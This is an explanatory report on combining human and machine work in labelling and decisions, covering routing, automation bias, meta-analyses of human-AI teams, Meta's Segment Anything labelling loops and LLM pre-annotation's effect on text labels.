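# Combining people and machines in labelling and decisions: efficiency, errors and feedback loops

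## How work is divided between people and machines, and how to tell whether it helps

Organisations that sort, grade or decide large numbers of cases often split the work between people and automated systems. Hospitals do this with scans, online platforms with posts, and AI companies with the examples they use to train new models. They hope for higher throughput (more items labelled or decided per hour of human work) and fewer errors, because people and machines tend to make mistakes on different cases. Whether they get these benefits depends largely on how they split the work, and a careless comparison can make a bad split look good.

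### Labels, ratings and how models learn from them

A label is the answer attached to an item, such as the word "spam" on an email or the outline of a car in a photograph. Google PAIR, a Google research group on people and AI, notes in its glossary that labels can come from users' actions as well as from people who write them deliberately. Models that learn from labelled items are called supervised, and the textbook chapter *Introduction to human-in-the-loop machine learning* (2021) puts them at "probably 90%" of machine learning applications.

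According to Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, a neural network learns by predicting an answer for each item in a batch, comparing each prediction with the label, adding the differences into a total called the loss, and adjusting its internal weights to reduce the loss. After many rounds, developers use the model to predict answers for unlabelled items. They also test it on labelled items held back from training. A consistent mistake in the labels can therefore go unnoticed, because the model learns the mistake and the test then counts it as correct.

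Some tasks have no obvious right answer, and writing a chatbot's reply is the standard example. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes people's preferences as a stand-in for a rule that nobody can state precisely. In the book's Manning edition, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between outputs and train a second model, the "reward model", to predict those preferences. Finally, they adjust the first model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly.

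Human labels and ratings cost money, so it matters which items people spend their time on. Active learning means choosing the unlabelled items that would teach the model most, often those where its current predictions are least certain. This reduces the amount of labelling needed, but the labelled items include too many hard cases to show how well the model does on ordinary ones. To measure that, an organisation needs an audit sample, which is a random selection of items that people judge without seeing the machine's answer.

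### Three ways to divide the work

In the first arrangement, the machine proposes an answer and a person reviews it. For example, a phone turns a spoken message into text, and the sender fixes the misheard words before sending it. When the machine proposes labels, this is called pre-annotation. The machine's answer stands unless the person changes it, so a tired or hurried reviewer produces labels that are recorded as human but are really the machine's.

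In the second, called assistance, the machine advises and a person decides. For example, a navigation app recommends a route, and the driver, who knows that the school run has just started, chooses which road to take. There is no answer until the person gives one, although the advice may influence it.

The third arrangement is routing, in which a rule sends each item either to the machine or to a person. A spam filter, for example, hides the messages it scores as almost certainly junk and leaves the rest for the reader. Google points out that a person chooses the cut-off score, rather than the model learning it in training. Whoever chooses it is deciding how many errors to accept in return for saving work.

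Pre-annotation and assistance both show people the machine's output before they have made up their own minds, which can bias their answers. Automation bias is the tendency to follow that output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, connect it to research from the 1990s, some of it in aircraft cockpits, on operators who deferred to an automated recommendation over their own correct judgement. Anchoring is a milder effect, in which a first suggested answer pulls a person's own answer towards it. Someone who has just read a machine's estimate of 400 people in a crowd photo will tend to give a number closer to 400 than someone who counts without seeing an estimate. This can happen even if they don't particularly trust the machine.

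Routing can avoid both effects if the people who receive the difficult items do not see the machine's guess. However, it needs a good signal for deciding where each item should go. The usual signal is confidence, a machine's or a person's own estimate of the chance that an answer is right. Confidence is well calibrated when it matches the actual share of right answers. For example, nine in ten answers given with 90% confidence should be correct.

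Calibration is not enough for routing, though, because confidence scores must also separate right answers from wrong ones. A machine that is right on 85% of items and reports 85% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for deciding which answers to check. Shi and colleagues found that rescaling the confidence scores of AI models brought the scores closer to the true rates of success but did not necessarily make them better at picking out errors.

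### Opportunity and risk

Suppose that a person and a machine have each answered the same items separately, and that someone knows the right answers. Shi and colleagues define two quantities:

Opportunity = P(person right, machine wrong)

Risk = P(person wrong, machine right)

Opportunity is the share of items on which using the person's answer would correct a machine error. Risk is the share on which it would replace a correct machine answer with a wrong one. Here is an invented example with 1,000 items.

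| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 720 | 80 |
| Person wrong | 130 | 70 |

The machine is right on 720 + 130 = 850 items, or 85%. The person is right on 720 + 80 = 800, or 80%. Opportunity is 8% and risk is 13%. A perfect router, which picks the right answer whenever either of them has it, would fail only on the 70 items that both get wrong. It would score 93%, eight percentage points more than the machine alone.

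That gain of eight points follows from a general rule. A perfect router's accuracy equals the machine's accuracy plus the opportunity (85 + 8), and it also equals the person's accuracy plus the risk (80 + 13). Subtract the accuracy of whichever source is better, and what remains is the smaller of the two quantities:

Gain of a perfect router over the better source = min(opportunity, risk)

A person's ability to correct many of the machine's errors does not by itself make a router useful. If the person also almost never spoils a correct answer, it makes sense to give them the whole job, and the router adds next to nothing.

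Nobody has a perfect router. A common safeguard is to give the person the final decision. In the example, if the person's own answer always replaces the machine's, this corrects 80 errors but introduces 130, so accuracy falls from 85% for the machine alone to 80%.

The gain from any rule for choosing between the person's answer and the machine's is the number of machine errors the person repairs minus the number of correct machine answers the person spoils. A rule that gives the person 60 of the 80 items they would repair and 20 of the 130 they would spoil raises accuracy from 85% to 89%. A rule that gives the person 60 of each leaves accuracy at 85% and adds the cost of the person's time.

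The opportunity depends on how far the person's and the machine's errors overlap, which can't be worked out from the accuracy figures of 85% and 80% alone. If the errors were independent, both would fail on 3% of items (0.20 × 0.15), which is 30 items instead of 70, and a perfect router would reach 97%. Shi and colleagues call the difference between the actual and independent rates of joint failure, here four points, the excess joint error. If all 150 of the machine's errors were among the person's 200, the opportunity would be zero, and no routing rule could raise accuracy by sending items to the person.

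Suppose the person in the table now sees the machine's answer first. Their correct answers rise from 720 to 810 on the 850 items that the machine gets right, but fall from 80 to 30 on the 150 that it gets wrong. Their overall accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, still below the machine's 85%. But the best accuracy that any router could achieve falls from 93% to 88%, because the person now catches fewer of the machine's errors. The person's accuracy alone doesn't show this loss. Shi and colleagues found this pattern when people judged the outputs and behaviour of AI systems, a setting in which the opportunity without assistance was 12.7% of items.

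The perfect router is the upper limit only for arrangements that choose between a person's finished answer and a machine's. People and machines can also work together to reach an answer that neither would have given alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people working with an AI model did better than they did alone, even on questions the model could not solve by itself. In the table, that would mean getting some of the 70 items in the bottom right corner right.

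Researchers call it complementarity when a person and a machine together do better than either does alone. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) define this in terms of error, so that the team's loss must be smaller than both the person's and the machine's. They are not satisfied with this condition as a gold standard, for good reasons. It can be checked only once the true answers are known, so it gives no guidance on a case still being decided. A poor reader and a poor machine can meet it by doing less badly together than either does alone. An average over all items can also hide a group of people for whom the team does worse. And a gain of a tenth of a point meets the condition just as a gain of ten points does, however many hours it took.

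The last of these complaints concerns efficiency. The comparison should include throughput as well as accuracy. A team that matches the person's accuracy with a third of the labour may be an excellent arrangement, even though it fails the test for complementarity. Using a lot of human labour only to match the machine's accuracy is wasteful.

### What the experiments lead one to expect

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Effects are given as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

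On average, the combinations of people and machines did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = -0.23, 95% interval -0.39 to -0.07), but clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64, 0.53 to 0.74).

These results do not conflict. In the 1,000-item example, a team that scores 83% is three points more accurate than the person alone and two points less accurate than the machine alone. Reporting only the first comparison makes the team look like a success. In MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the press statement on the study, Vaccaro warned that many organisations "may be overestimating the effectiveness of their current systems". The comparison with people alone is the one that matters where law, ethics or safety rules out leaving the decision to a machine, but it cannot show that adding a person improves on the machine's accuracy.

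Two distinctions account for part of the spread behind these averages. The first is the type of task. When participants chose among fixed options or gave a number, as in 336 of the 370 effect sizes, people and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone (g = -0.27). When participants produced open-ended content such as text, the estimate was positive (g = 0.19), but it rests on only 34 effect sizes and its confidence interval includes zero. Most labelling and most of the decisions that organisations hand to machines involve choosing among fixed options or giving a number, the kind of task where the combination did worse.

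The second is whether the people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = -0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

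In more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. To explain the pattern, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves and when to trust the machine. Their data cannot test this hypothesis, but it agrees with the arithmetic above. When the person is more accurate than the machine, the opportunity to correct its errors exceeds the risk of introducing new ones, so a poor decision to overrule it does less harm. As machines improve, they will outperform people at more tasks, and on such tasks giving people the final decision has tended to lower accuracy.

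Two popular remedies did not help in this collection. Neither showing people an explanation of the AI's output nor showing them its confidence made a significant difference. Splitting the task in advance looked more promising, but only three experiments tried it, and they disagree:

- Hemmer and colleagues trained an image classifier that also estimated how confident a person would be about each image. It kept the images on which its own confidence was higher and sent the rest to people. The team reached 84% accuracy, against 67% for people and 75% for the AI.
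- Lee and colleagues had physical therapists give feedback on a patient's features to an AI system, which then produced the assessment. That reached 93%, against 75% for therapists and 87% for the AI without their input.
- Lai and colleagues had people edit summaries that an AI had drafted. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the raw drafts at 4.7 but worse than the 5.8 for summaries that people wrote from scratch.

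The third result is a reason for caution about pre-annotation, because a draft can save typing but still make the finished work worse.

Vaccaro and colleagues note several caveats. The findings apply to the tasks that researchers chose to study, which may not resemble working practice. The collection leaves out tasks that a person or a machine cannot do alone. Results vary widely between experiments, and the factors examined explain only part of the variation. Many experiments also used a single measure of accuracy, which treats all errors as equal. In radiology, a person who slightly lowers average accuracy might still be worth having if they prevent rare fatal errors. Tests for publication bias found no sign of it in the comparison with the better of person or machine alone, but did find signs in the comparison with people alone, so the 0.64 may be somewhat too high.

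The most obvious caveat is that the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023 and used systems far weaker than those of 2026, some of them simple statistical models. Even within that period there were signs of improvement, with the yearly average rising from -0.56 in 2020 to 0.11 in 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, points out that the 2022–23 experiments alone show no overall effect. In 2024 it was reasonable to guess that better systems would soon turn the loss into a gain.

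Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated an earlier analysis for generative AI on an almost entirely new set of studies and found the same pattern. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone (g = 0.53, across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = -0.35, -0.52 to -0.18, across the 171 effect sizes from experiments that also tested the AI alone). Results on both measures were better when people and AI divided the work, but this analysis was exploratory and cannot show that the division was the cause. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for this update, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the individual figures are less reliable than the direction of the effects.

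Individual cases can show gains even when the average is a loss. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, people answered questions alone and with AI models. They got 55.5% right alone. People working with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, outperformed GPT-4o alone.

The design of the experiments may also understate how well collaboration can work. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. They found that the typical study gave participants one session, about 30 items, no practice and no feedback on their answers, which left little chance to learn when to distrust the machine. Only ten of the 74 told participants the correct answers in at least some conditions, and those conditions tended to do better. The difference was largest when the AI also gave explanations: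 g was about 0.3 with feedback on outcomes and -0.31 without it, although the interval for the first estimate includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the result. Still, telling reviewers how their past decisions turned out takes little effort, and it is a more plausible remedy than explanations alone.

### When the output changes the next input

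All these measures treat the items and the people as fixed, but in a feedback loop a system's outputs change the data or the people that later shape the system. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes five types, which fall roughly into three groups. Some loops affect the data collected, as when a hiring model receives outcome data only for the people it helped to hire. Others affect the outcome itself, as when a lender charges a risky applicant a higher rate and so makes default more likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) adds the opposite case, in which a hospital gives extra care to a patient whom a model has flagged for likely readmission, and so prevents the readmission. The remaining loops change the people, as when recommended news shifts a reader's opinions and the next recommendations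 follow the shift.

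## Image labelling at Meta: a model that helps to label its own training data

A feedback loop can also work in a developer's favour. Meta has released three generations of an image model called Segment Anything (SAM). While building each one, its researchers used early versions of the model to help people label pictures, then trained better versions on those labels. They published timings and quality checks for all three generations, which show where the process saved time and how well the checks guarded against mistakes.

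### Masks and how to compare them

The models perform segmentation: they mark which pixels of an image belong to an object. The marked area is called a mask. A mask of a bicycle follows the frame and wheels, whereas a box around the bicycle also includes a lot of road. Masks are useful for photo editing, robotics and medical imaging, but they take a long time to draw by hand.

To compare two masks of the same object, researchers divide the area that both cover by the area that at least one covers. This ratio, called intersection over union (IoU), is 1 for identical masks and 0 for masks that don't overlap. An error of the same size in pixels lowers the IoU much more for small objects. Suppose one person marks a square of 10 by 10 pixels and another marks the same square two pixels further to the right. The two squares share 80 pixels and together cover 120, so the IoU is 0.67. With squares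 of 100 by 100 pixels, the same two-pixel shift gives an IoU of 0.96.

### The first model: from clicks to automatic masks

*Segment Anything* (Kirillov, Mintun and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-stage labelling process. In the first stage, professional annotators clicked on an object, SAM proposed a mask almost instantly, and the annotators corrected it with more clicks or a digital brush and eraser. The researchers retrained SAM six times on the growing collection of masks. The average time per mask fell from 34 to 14 seconds, and the average number of masks per image rose from 20 to 44. This stage produced 4.3 million masks.

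By then, people were spending much of their time on objects that the model could already handle. In the next stage, the software filled in the masks it was confident about, and people labelled only what was left. The average time per mask went back up to 34 seconds because the remaining objects were harder. Seconds per mask is a fair measure of throughput only when the difficulty of the objects stays the same, so this rise didn't mean that the system was getting worse. The average image now had 72 masks, and people had added 5.9 million masks of the kind the model still needed to learn from.

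The last stage involved no annotators. The researchers prompted SAM with a grid of 32 by 32 points on each image and collected the masks it proposed. They kept a mask if the model predicted a high IoU for it and if its outline barely moved when they slightly changed the cut-off for including a pixel. This is a form of routing by confidence, except that the researchers discarded low-confidence masks instead of sending them to a person. This stage produced 1.1 billion masks on 11 million images. At 14 seconds per mask, people would have needed more than four million hours to make them.

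A model trained only on these automatic masks scored about half a point lower in average IoU than one trained on all the masks, so Meta released only the automatic ones. These still depended on people's work, because the version of SAM that produced them had been trained on the 10.2 million masks from the earlier stages.

### The second model: following objects through video

Labelling video takes more work than labelling single images, because following one object through a ten-second clip at six labelled frames a second takes 60 masks. For *SAM 2*, Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues (2024) used three labelling methods in turn. Annotators first used the original SAM on each frame separately. They then drew a mask on one frame, had an early version of SAM 2 carry it through the clip, and redrew it wherever the tracking failed. With the full SAM 2, they could usually correct a mask with a click or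 two, because the model kept a memory of the object from other frames.

To compare the methods, the researchers had three groups of annotators label the same 452 objects in 169 videos. They used the slow frame-by-frame labels as the reference and counted a mask as agreeing if its IoU with the reference was above 0.75.

| Method | Seconds per frame | Frames edited by hand | Agreement, all objects | Small | Medium | Large |
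|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM on every frame | 37.8 | 100% | (reference) | | | |
| SAM plus early tracking | 7.4 | 23% | 86.4% | 71.3% | 80.4% | 97.9% |
| Full SAM 2 | 4.5 | 19% | 89.1% | 72.8% | 81.8% | 100% |

The final method was 8.4 times as fast as the first, and its masks agreed with the first method's 89.1% of the time. For small objects, with an area of at most 32 by 32 pixels in the first frame, agreement was only 72.8%. Some of the disagreement arises because IoU is strict on small shapes. Some may be ordinary variation between annotators, but the comparison doesn't include how often two groups using the slow method would agree with each other. For someone who needs masks of distant pedestrians, the small-object figure is more relevant than the overall one.

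To test whether the extra labels from faster labelling improved the model, Ravi and colleagues trained SAM 2 on the data available after each phase, keeping the number of training steps fixed. They scored each version from 0 to 100 on a measure that combines the overlap of masks with the accuracy of their outlines. On their own validation videos, the score rose from 50.0 with existing public data to 53.0, 58.8 and 62.5 after the three phases, and to 63.2 once they added automatic masks that had passed a human check. On nine outside datasets, it rose from 62.5 to 66.9, 70.9, 71.2 and 71.5 over the same stages.

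The third phase produced by far the most labels, with 197,000 tracked objects against 16,000 in the first, and each label took little effort. But on the outside datasets, whose videos were unlike Meta's own, it added only 0.3 points, compared with 4.4 from the first phase.

### The third model: people correct what the verifiers reject

The first two models mainly relied on someone pointing at an object. SAM 3, released in November 2025, can take a short phrase such as "yellow school bus" and mask every matching object in an image or video. That makes labelling harder, because someone now has to decide whether the phrase applies at all and whether the masks cover every example of it. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, split the job into steps:

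1. AI models propose phrases for an image, including some for objects that are not in it.
2. SAM 3 draws a mask around each object that it matches to the phrase.
3. A verifier accepts or rejects each mask.
4. A verifier checks whether the accepted masks cover every example of the phrase.
5. If something is missing, a person adds, removes or edits masks. If nothing is missing, the labels go straight into the dataset.

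The phrases for absent objects train the model to mark nothing when the named object isn't in the image. For a photo of a Siamese cat, the system might propose "tabby cat", and it keeps such a phrase only if the current SAM 3 wrongly marks something in response. Adding 30 of these phrases per image raised the correlation between the predicted and actual presence of objects from 0.44 to 0.68.

At first, people did all the verifying, on 4.3 million pairs of an image and a phrase. The researchers then used these accept and reject decisions to train AI verifiers, starting from Llama 3.2, a Meta language model that can also process images. For each mask, the verifier receives the image with the mask drawn on it, the phrase and a short version of the annotators' guidelines, and it picks one of five answers. A second verifier, which checks completeness, picks one of six. People's corrections also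 provided training examples, because a mask added by hand can be used as an example of a good mask, and an image that a person has finished as an example of a complete one.

To test the AI verifiers, the researchers took items that several people had reviewed, held back one person's answer and treated the majority answer among the others as correct. On mask quality, the AI verifier was right 77.7% of the time and the person 75.0%. On completeness, the figures were 81.1% and 81.8%. The AI verifiers were therefore about as accurate as a single human checker, who by this standard is wrong on about one item in four or five.

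Carion and colleagues timed four ways of labelling the same images, using food and drink phrases that neither SAM 3 nor the verifiers had trained on. The times are in seconds per phrase.

| | People start from the phrase | People start from SAM 3's masks | Verify, then correct: people only | Verify, then correct: AI verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object present | 236 | 205 | 207 | 152 |
| Object absent | 71 | 70 | 30 | 6 |
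| Average for Meta's mix | 90 | 86 | 50 | 23 |

Pre-annotation alone saved only four seconds out of 90. Splitting the job into quick accept-or-reject decisions saved far more, even when people did every step. AI verifiers then cut the average time from 50 seconds to 23, the doubling of throughput that Meta reports.

That gain depends on the share of phrases that describe objects absent from the image. In Meta's data the share is 88.5%, and these phrases account for about three quarters of the time that the AI verifiers saved. When the object was present, the AI verifiers cut the time only from 207 to 152 seconds, so a project in which every phrase matched something would work about 1.4 times as fast with them.

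In video, machine proposals made people slower. The researchers compared annotators who started from a phrase alone with annotators who verified and corrected proposed masks, using only phrases whose objects were present. The second group took 3,221 seconds per phrase against 2,307, or 40% longer, because checking and repairing a moving mask is laborious. But they also labelled 9% more objects, since the proposals drew their attention to things the first group had overlooked. Each extra object took about an hour of additional work. That isn't worthwhile for bulk training data, but it may be for a test set, where a missing object makes a correct detection look like an error. People working from scratch also miss things, so their labels are an imperfect standard.

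### Why the loop improved the model

Errors in masks, such as a mask placed on a coat rack instead of a person, are easy to see and usually quick to fix. *IndoorCrowd*, a 2026 dataset of people in busy indoor scenes, provides an outside check by comparing SAM 3's automatic labels with human ones on 620 video frames. In the most crowded scene, SAM 3 made 3,596 detections for 2,128 people, and only 52% were correct. However, it found at least 88% of the people in every scene and its outlines were mostly good, so an annotator's main job was to delete surplus masks, which is much quicker than drawing new ones. On a subjective question, such as whether a comment is rude, an annotator has nothing visible to check a wrong suggestion against, so anchoring is harder to resist.

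Meta also directed people's effort to cases where its models failed, which is a kind of active learning. Besides using phrases that SAM 3 got wrong, the researchers asked SAM 2's annotators to look for objects that needed corrections on at least two frames. In an experiment that supports this choice, Ravi and colleagues trained one model on the 50,000 tracked objects that annotators had edited most and another on 50,000 chosen at random. The model trained on heavily edited objects scored 66.2 on the validation videos, against 63.7 for the other, but did slightly worse on still images. Training on all 190,000 objects gave 69.9, so choosing hard cases made a given number of labels more useful for video, but more labels still helped.

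Separate checkers kept bad labels out. For SAM 2, a different group of annotators judged each finished track and sent unsatisfactory ones back. In a SAM 3 experiment on food and drink images, training on the model's raw proposals helped a little, and training on proposals filtered by AI verifiers helped much more. With enough data, the filtered proposals worked as well as labels that people had checked and corrected, but only when the researchers mixed in an equal amount of high-quality data from other subjects. Without that data, the AI-only labels did worse, mainly because they left objects out, and a model that learns only from its own uncorrected outputs has no way to learn what it missed.

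Meta could also check whether the loop was working. The SAM 2 team labelled its validation and test videos with the slow frame-by-frame method to avoid favouring SAM 2. For the main image test of SAM 3, three annotators labelled each phrase from scratch without seeing SAM 3's output, except that many phrases for absent objects got only one human label each. If annotators had corrected SAM 3's drafts, any mistakes they missed would have been counted as correct. SAM 3 scored 54.1 on this test, against an estimated 72.8 for people, so the test could still reveal many of the model's errors. Neither test set was fully independent of Meta's models, because annotators used the original SAM to help draw the masks, and the way it traces outlines may have affected them.

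Other teams have copied the loop but have not always taken this precaution. In *SurgSLOT*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a version of SAM 2 to label surgical videos, retraining it when 10%, 30% and 60% of the frames were done. One annotator labelled 200 surgical instruments both by hand, at 3 masks a minute, and with the model's help, at 26. Annotators reviewed every mask, and a senior surgeon had the final say. Most of the test sets came from existing human labels, but for one, made up of four hysterectomy videos, the model drafted the labels for most of the frames and people corrected them. The review was careful, but any draft error that survived it would favour models similar to the one that made the draft, and SurgSLOT is itself built on SAM 2 and SAM 3.

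### What the measures could miss

In the first SAM project, annotators checked the quality of the automatic masks by improving all of those in 500 random images, about 50,000 masks. Of the originals, 94% had an IoU above 0.9 with the improved version. Kirillov and colleagues compared this with earlier estimates of 85–91% IoU for the consistency between human annotators. But the annotators in the check started from SAM's mask and used SAM to edit it, so any small flaw they left alone counted as agreement. The check also covered only objects that already had a mask, so the 94% doesn't measure how many objects SAM missed.

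SAM 3's completeness check addresses part of this problem by looking for missing examples of a given phrase, but it doesn't cover objects that no phrase describes. AI models also proposed many of the phrases in the image test, so a type of object that they regularly miss could be absent from both the training data and the test. In the surgical project, the annotators who converted older datasets could refine or remove masks but added no new objects, so anything the original labellers had missed remained unlabelled.

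Errors that the verifiers share with the model are harder to detect. Suppose SAM 3 masks a yellow delivery van as a school bus and the AI verifiers accept the result. No person sees it, and the next version of SAM 3 is trained to label the van as a bus. The verifiers' average accuracy doesn't show how often this happens, because that depends on their accuracy on the items that SAM 3 gets wrong. There is good evidence that they catch many of these errors, though some still pass both verifiers. When Carion and colleagues added both verifiers to the finished model, its score on the image test rose from 54.0 to 62.3, closing nearly half the gap to human performance.

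The danger is greatest with unfamiliar material. SAM 3 performs poorly on specialised concepts such as aircraft types and medical terms, and in a new field the completeness verifier is typically worse than people until it has trained on a few thousand examples from that field. Meta's evidence on speed is also stronger than its evidence on quality here, because the researchers timed all four labelling methods but inferred from the verifiers' accuracy that the labels were equally good.

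The natural remedy is an audit in which people redo from scratch a sample of the labels that the verifiers accepted. *ShadowTransfer* (2026), a dataset of shadows in overhead images, used something close to this. Its annotators corrected a model's drafts, working about four times as fast as before, and each session of 105 images included five with fixed reference masks. These five images can reveal whether annotators have started to accept the model's mistakes, provided that the reference masks are themselves sound. The team also compared the finished labels with the final model's predictions, which is a good way to find careless slips but cannot find a mistake that the annotator and the model both made.

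## Text labelling when people review a model's suggestions

The right label for a text is often less clear than the right outline for an object. Readers may reasonably disagree about whether a remark expresses mistrust of vaccines or just weariness with the subject, and seeing a suggested label can lead them to accept it before they have thought about the text. Even so, pre-annotation by large language models (LLMs), the type of model behind chatbots, has become a common way to label text.

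### When several answers are reasonable

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this arrangement in a preregistered experiment, recording their hypotheses before they collected the data. The latest version of the paper, dated 21 July 2025, lists 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations, but the abstract in the conference proceedings lists 350 annotators.

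The researchers recruited the annotators online and gave them excerpts from small-group conversations, with a list of themes to use as labels. One set of 200 excerpts came from discussions in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination and had 20 possible labels. Another 200 came from conversations in Boston before its 2021 mayoral election and had 41 possible labels. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

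For the New York excerpts, one group worked without suggestions. A second group saw a list of "suggested tags" from OpenAI's GPT-4 beneath each excerpt. A third saw the same list with a note that it came from AI. A fourth saw GPT-4's labels already highlighted on the form. The researchers then repeated the plain list condition twice, once with suggestions from Meta's Llama 3.1 and once with GPT-4 on the Boston excerpts.

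The suggestions didn't save time, which is the usual reason for using them. Annotators took an average of 54 seconds per New York excerpt without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them. For Boston excerpts, the average rose from 72 to 84 seconds. The aided groups also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which may account for the extra time, so the experiment doesn't show that suggestions slow people down.

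Annotators liked the suggestions. Those who had them generally reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task, although they did no better on questions testing basic understanding. They also adopted most of GPT-4's suggestions. The table gives the share of GPT-4's labels for the New York excerpts that annotators also chose.

| Annotators who had to agree | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
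|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Without suggestions, annotators found four excerpts in which New Yorkers based their vaccine decision on data, making it the rarest of the three personal motives on the list. With GPT-4's suggestions, they found 19, and the motive tied for second. A health department planning a campaign could draw opposite conclusions about whether to lead with statistics, depending on which set of labels it used.

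Showing annotators the suggestions also raised the models' measured performance. Schroeder and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of unaided annotators and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's scores were 0.44 and 0.79. The models' answers were identical in both comparisons, so the increase came entirely from the change in the human labels.

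Grammar researchers encountered this problem before LLMs existed. People who label sentence structure often do so by correcting an automatic tool's output. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) treated the resulting bias as a case of anchoring and measured its effect on the tools' test scores.

Part of the rise from 0.47 to 0.79 may reflect better labels. Someone choosing among 20 labels can easily overlook one that fits, and a suggestion may bring it to mind. Agreement among unaided annotators was only low or medium, so their majority vote was an unreliable standard, and 0.47 may understate GPT-4's accuracy. The experiment had no expert labels to show how much of the change was improvement. Either way, 0.79 is not a valid measure of GPT-4's accuracy, because its suggestions influenced the labels it was scored against.

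GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 are also old models by 2026 standards. Newer models should make fewer plain mistakes, which would make their suggestions safer for tasks that have a right answer. For tasks that don't, more fluent and plausible suggestions could just as well influence people's labels more.

### How agreement can rise while information is lost

Project managers often treat agreement between annotators as a sign of quality, because an answer that two people reach independently is more likely to be right. But if both have seen the same model's suggestion, their answers are not independent, and they may agree only because both followed it.

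In an invented set of 100 comments, 60% of annotators would call each comment rude and 40% would not. A model suggests "rude" every time, and a quarter of the people who would have disagreed accept the suggestion, so the share who disagree falls from 40% to 30%. The chance that two annotators give the same answer rises from 52% (0.6² + 0.4²) to 58% (0.7² + 0.3²). The effect is larger if five people label each comment and the majority decides.

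| | Without the suggestion | With the suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators who say "rude" | 60% | 70% |
| Chance that two annotators agree | 52% | 58% |
| Comments with a majority for "rude" | 68 | 84 |
| Comments with a majority for "not rude" | 32 | 16 |

The labels have improved by the usual measures, although nobody has learned anything new about the comments. The annotators agree more, and the model's score against the majority vote has risen from 68% to 84%. But a developer who wants to know how many readers would object to a moderator's decision now gets 30% instead of 40%. If the model had suggested "not rude" and a quarter of the majority had switched, the split would have become 45% rude to 55% not rude, reversing the majority verdict.

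Whether this matters depends on why people disagree. A suggestion that makes their labels more alike may remove errors if some of them misread the text. But if they have different standards of politeness, their disagreement is part of what the labels were supposed to record.

Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?*, found this kind of convergence in social media comments about the housing market. Annotators labelled how concerned each writer was and what the writer blamed for high prices. They worked unaided in the first round and corrected an LLM's labels in the second. Agreement was much higher in the second round, and the mix of labels changed significantly. The LLM's own labels showed no similar shift, which makes it less likely that the comments differed between rounds. Practice from the first round could explain some of the extra agreement,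 but Francis and colleagues conclude that pre-annotation weakened the annotators' individual judgement.

*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2025) found milder effects in video labelling. Eighteen volunteers marked where events began and ended in surveillance-style clips, named the events and said whether each was normal or abnormal. Each person labelled five clips from scratch and five with a model's proposed segments on screen, for 180 sessions in all. Suggestions cut the average time from 190 to 146 seconds, or 23%.

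Agreement between annotators rose from 0.62 to 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. They seem to have converged mostly on timing. The spread of end times for matched events fell by about 40%, whereas the variety of event names barely changed and the variety of normal/abnormal judgements fell only slightly. If people mostly stopped differing over the exact second at which a fight ended, little of value was lost. Annotators left 24% of the suggestions untouched and relabelled half, so they were not simply accepting what the model proposed.

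Gutiérrez and colleagues are careful not to claim more than that. Each clip had an average of only three annotators per condition, so a minority view could disappear without changing the totals much. People who edit a suggestion may also still follow its outline of events. The aided segments scored higher on one measure of coherence, 0.41 against 0.28, but that measure used the same family of model as the suggestions, so it probably favoured them.

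The difference in speed between the two experiments is probably due to how much work a suggestion can save. Drawing segments on a timeline is fiddly, and a suggestion saves some of that work, much as SAM's masks spared annotators a lot of tracing. Ticking a theme on a form takes only a moment. Most of the work is reading the excerpt and thinking about it, which a conscientious reviewer has to do even with a suggestion.

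### Catching wrong suggestions

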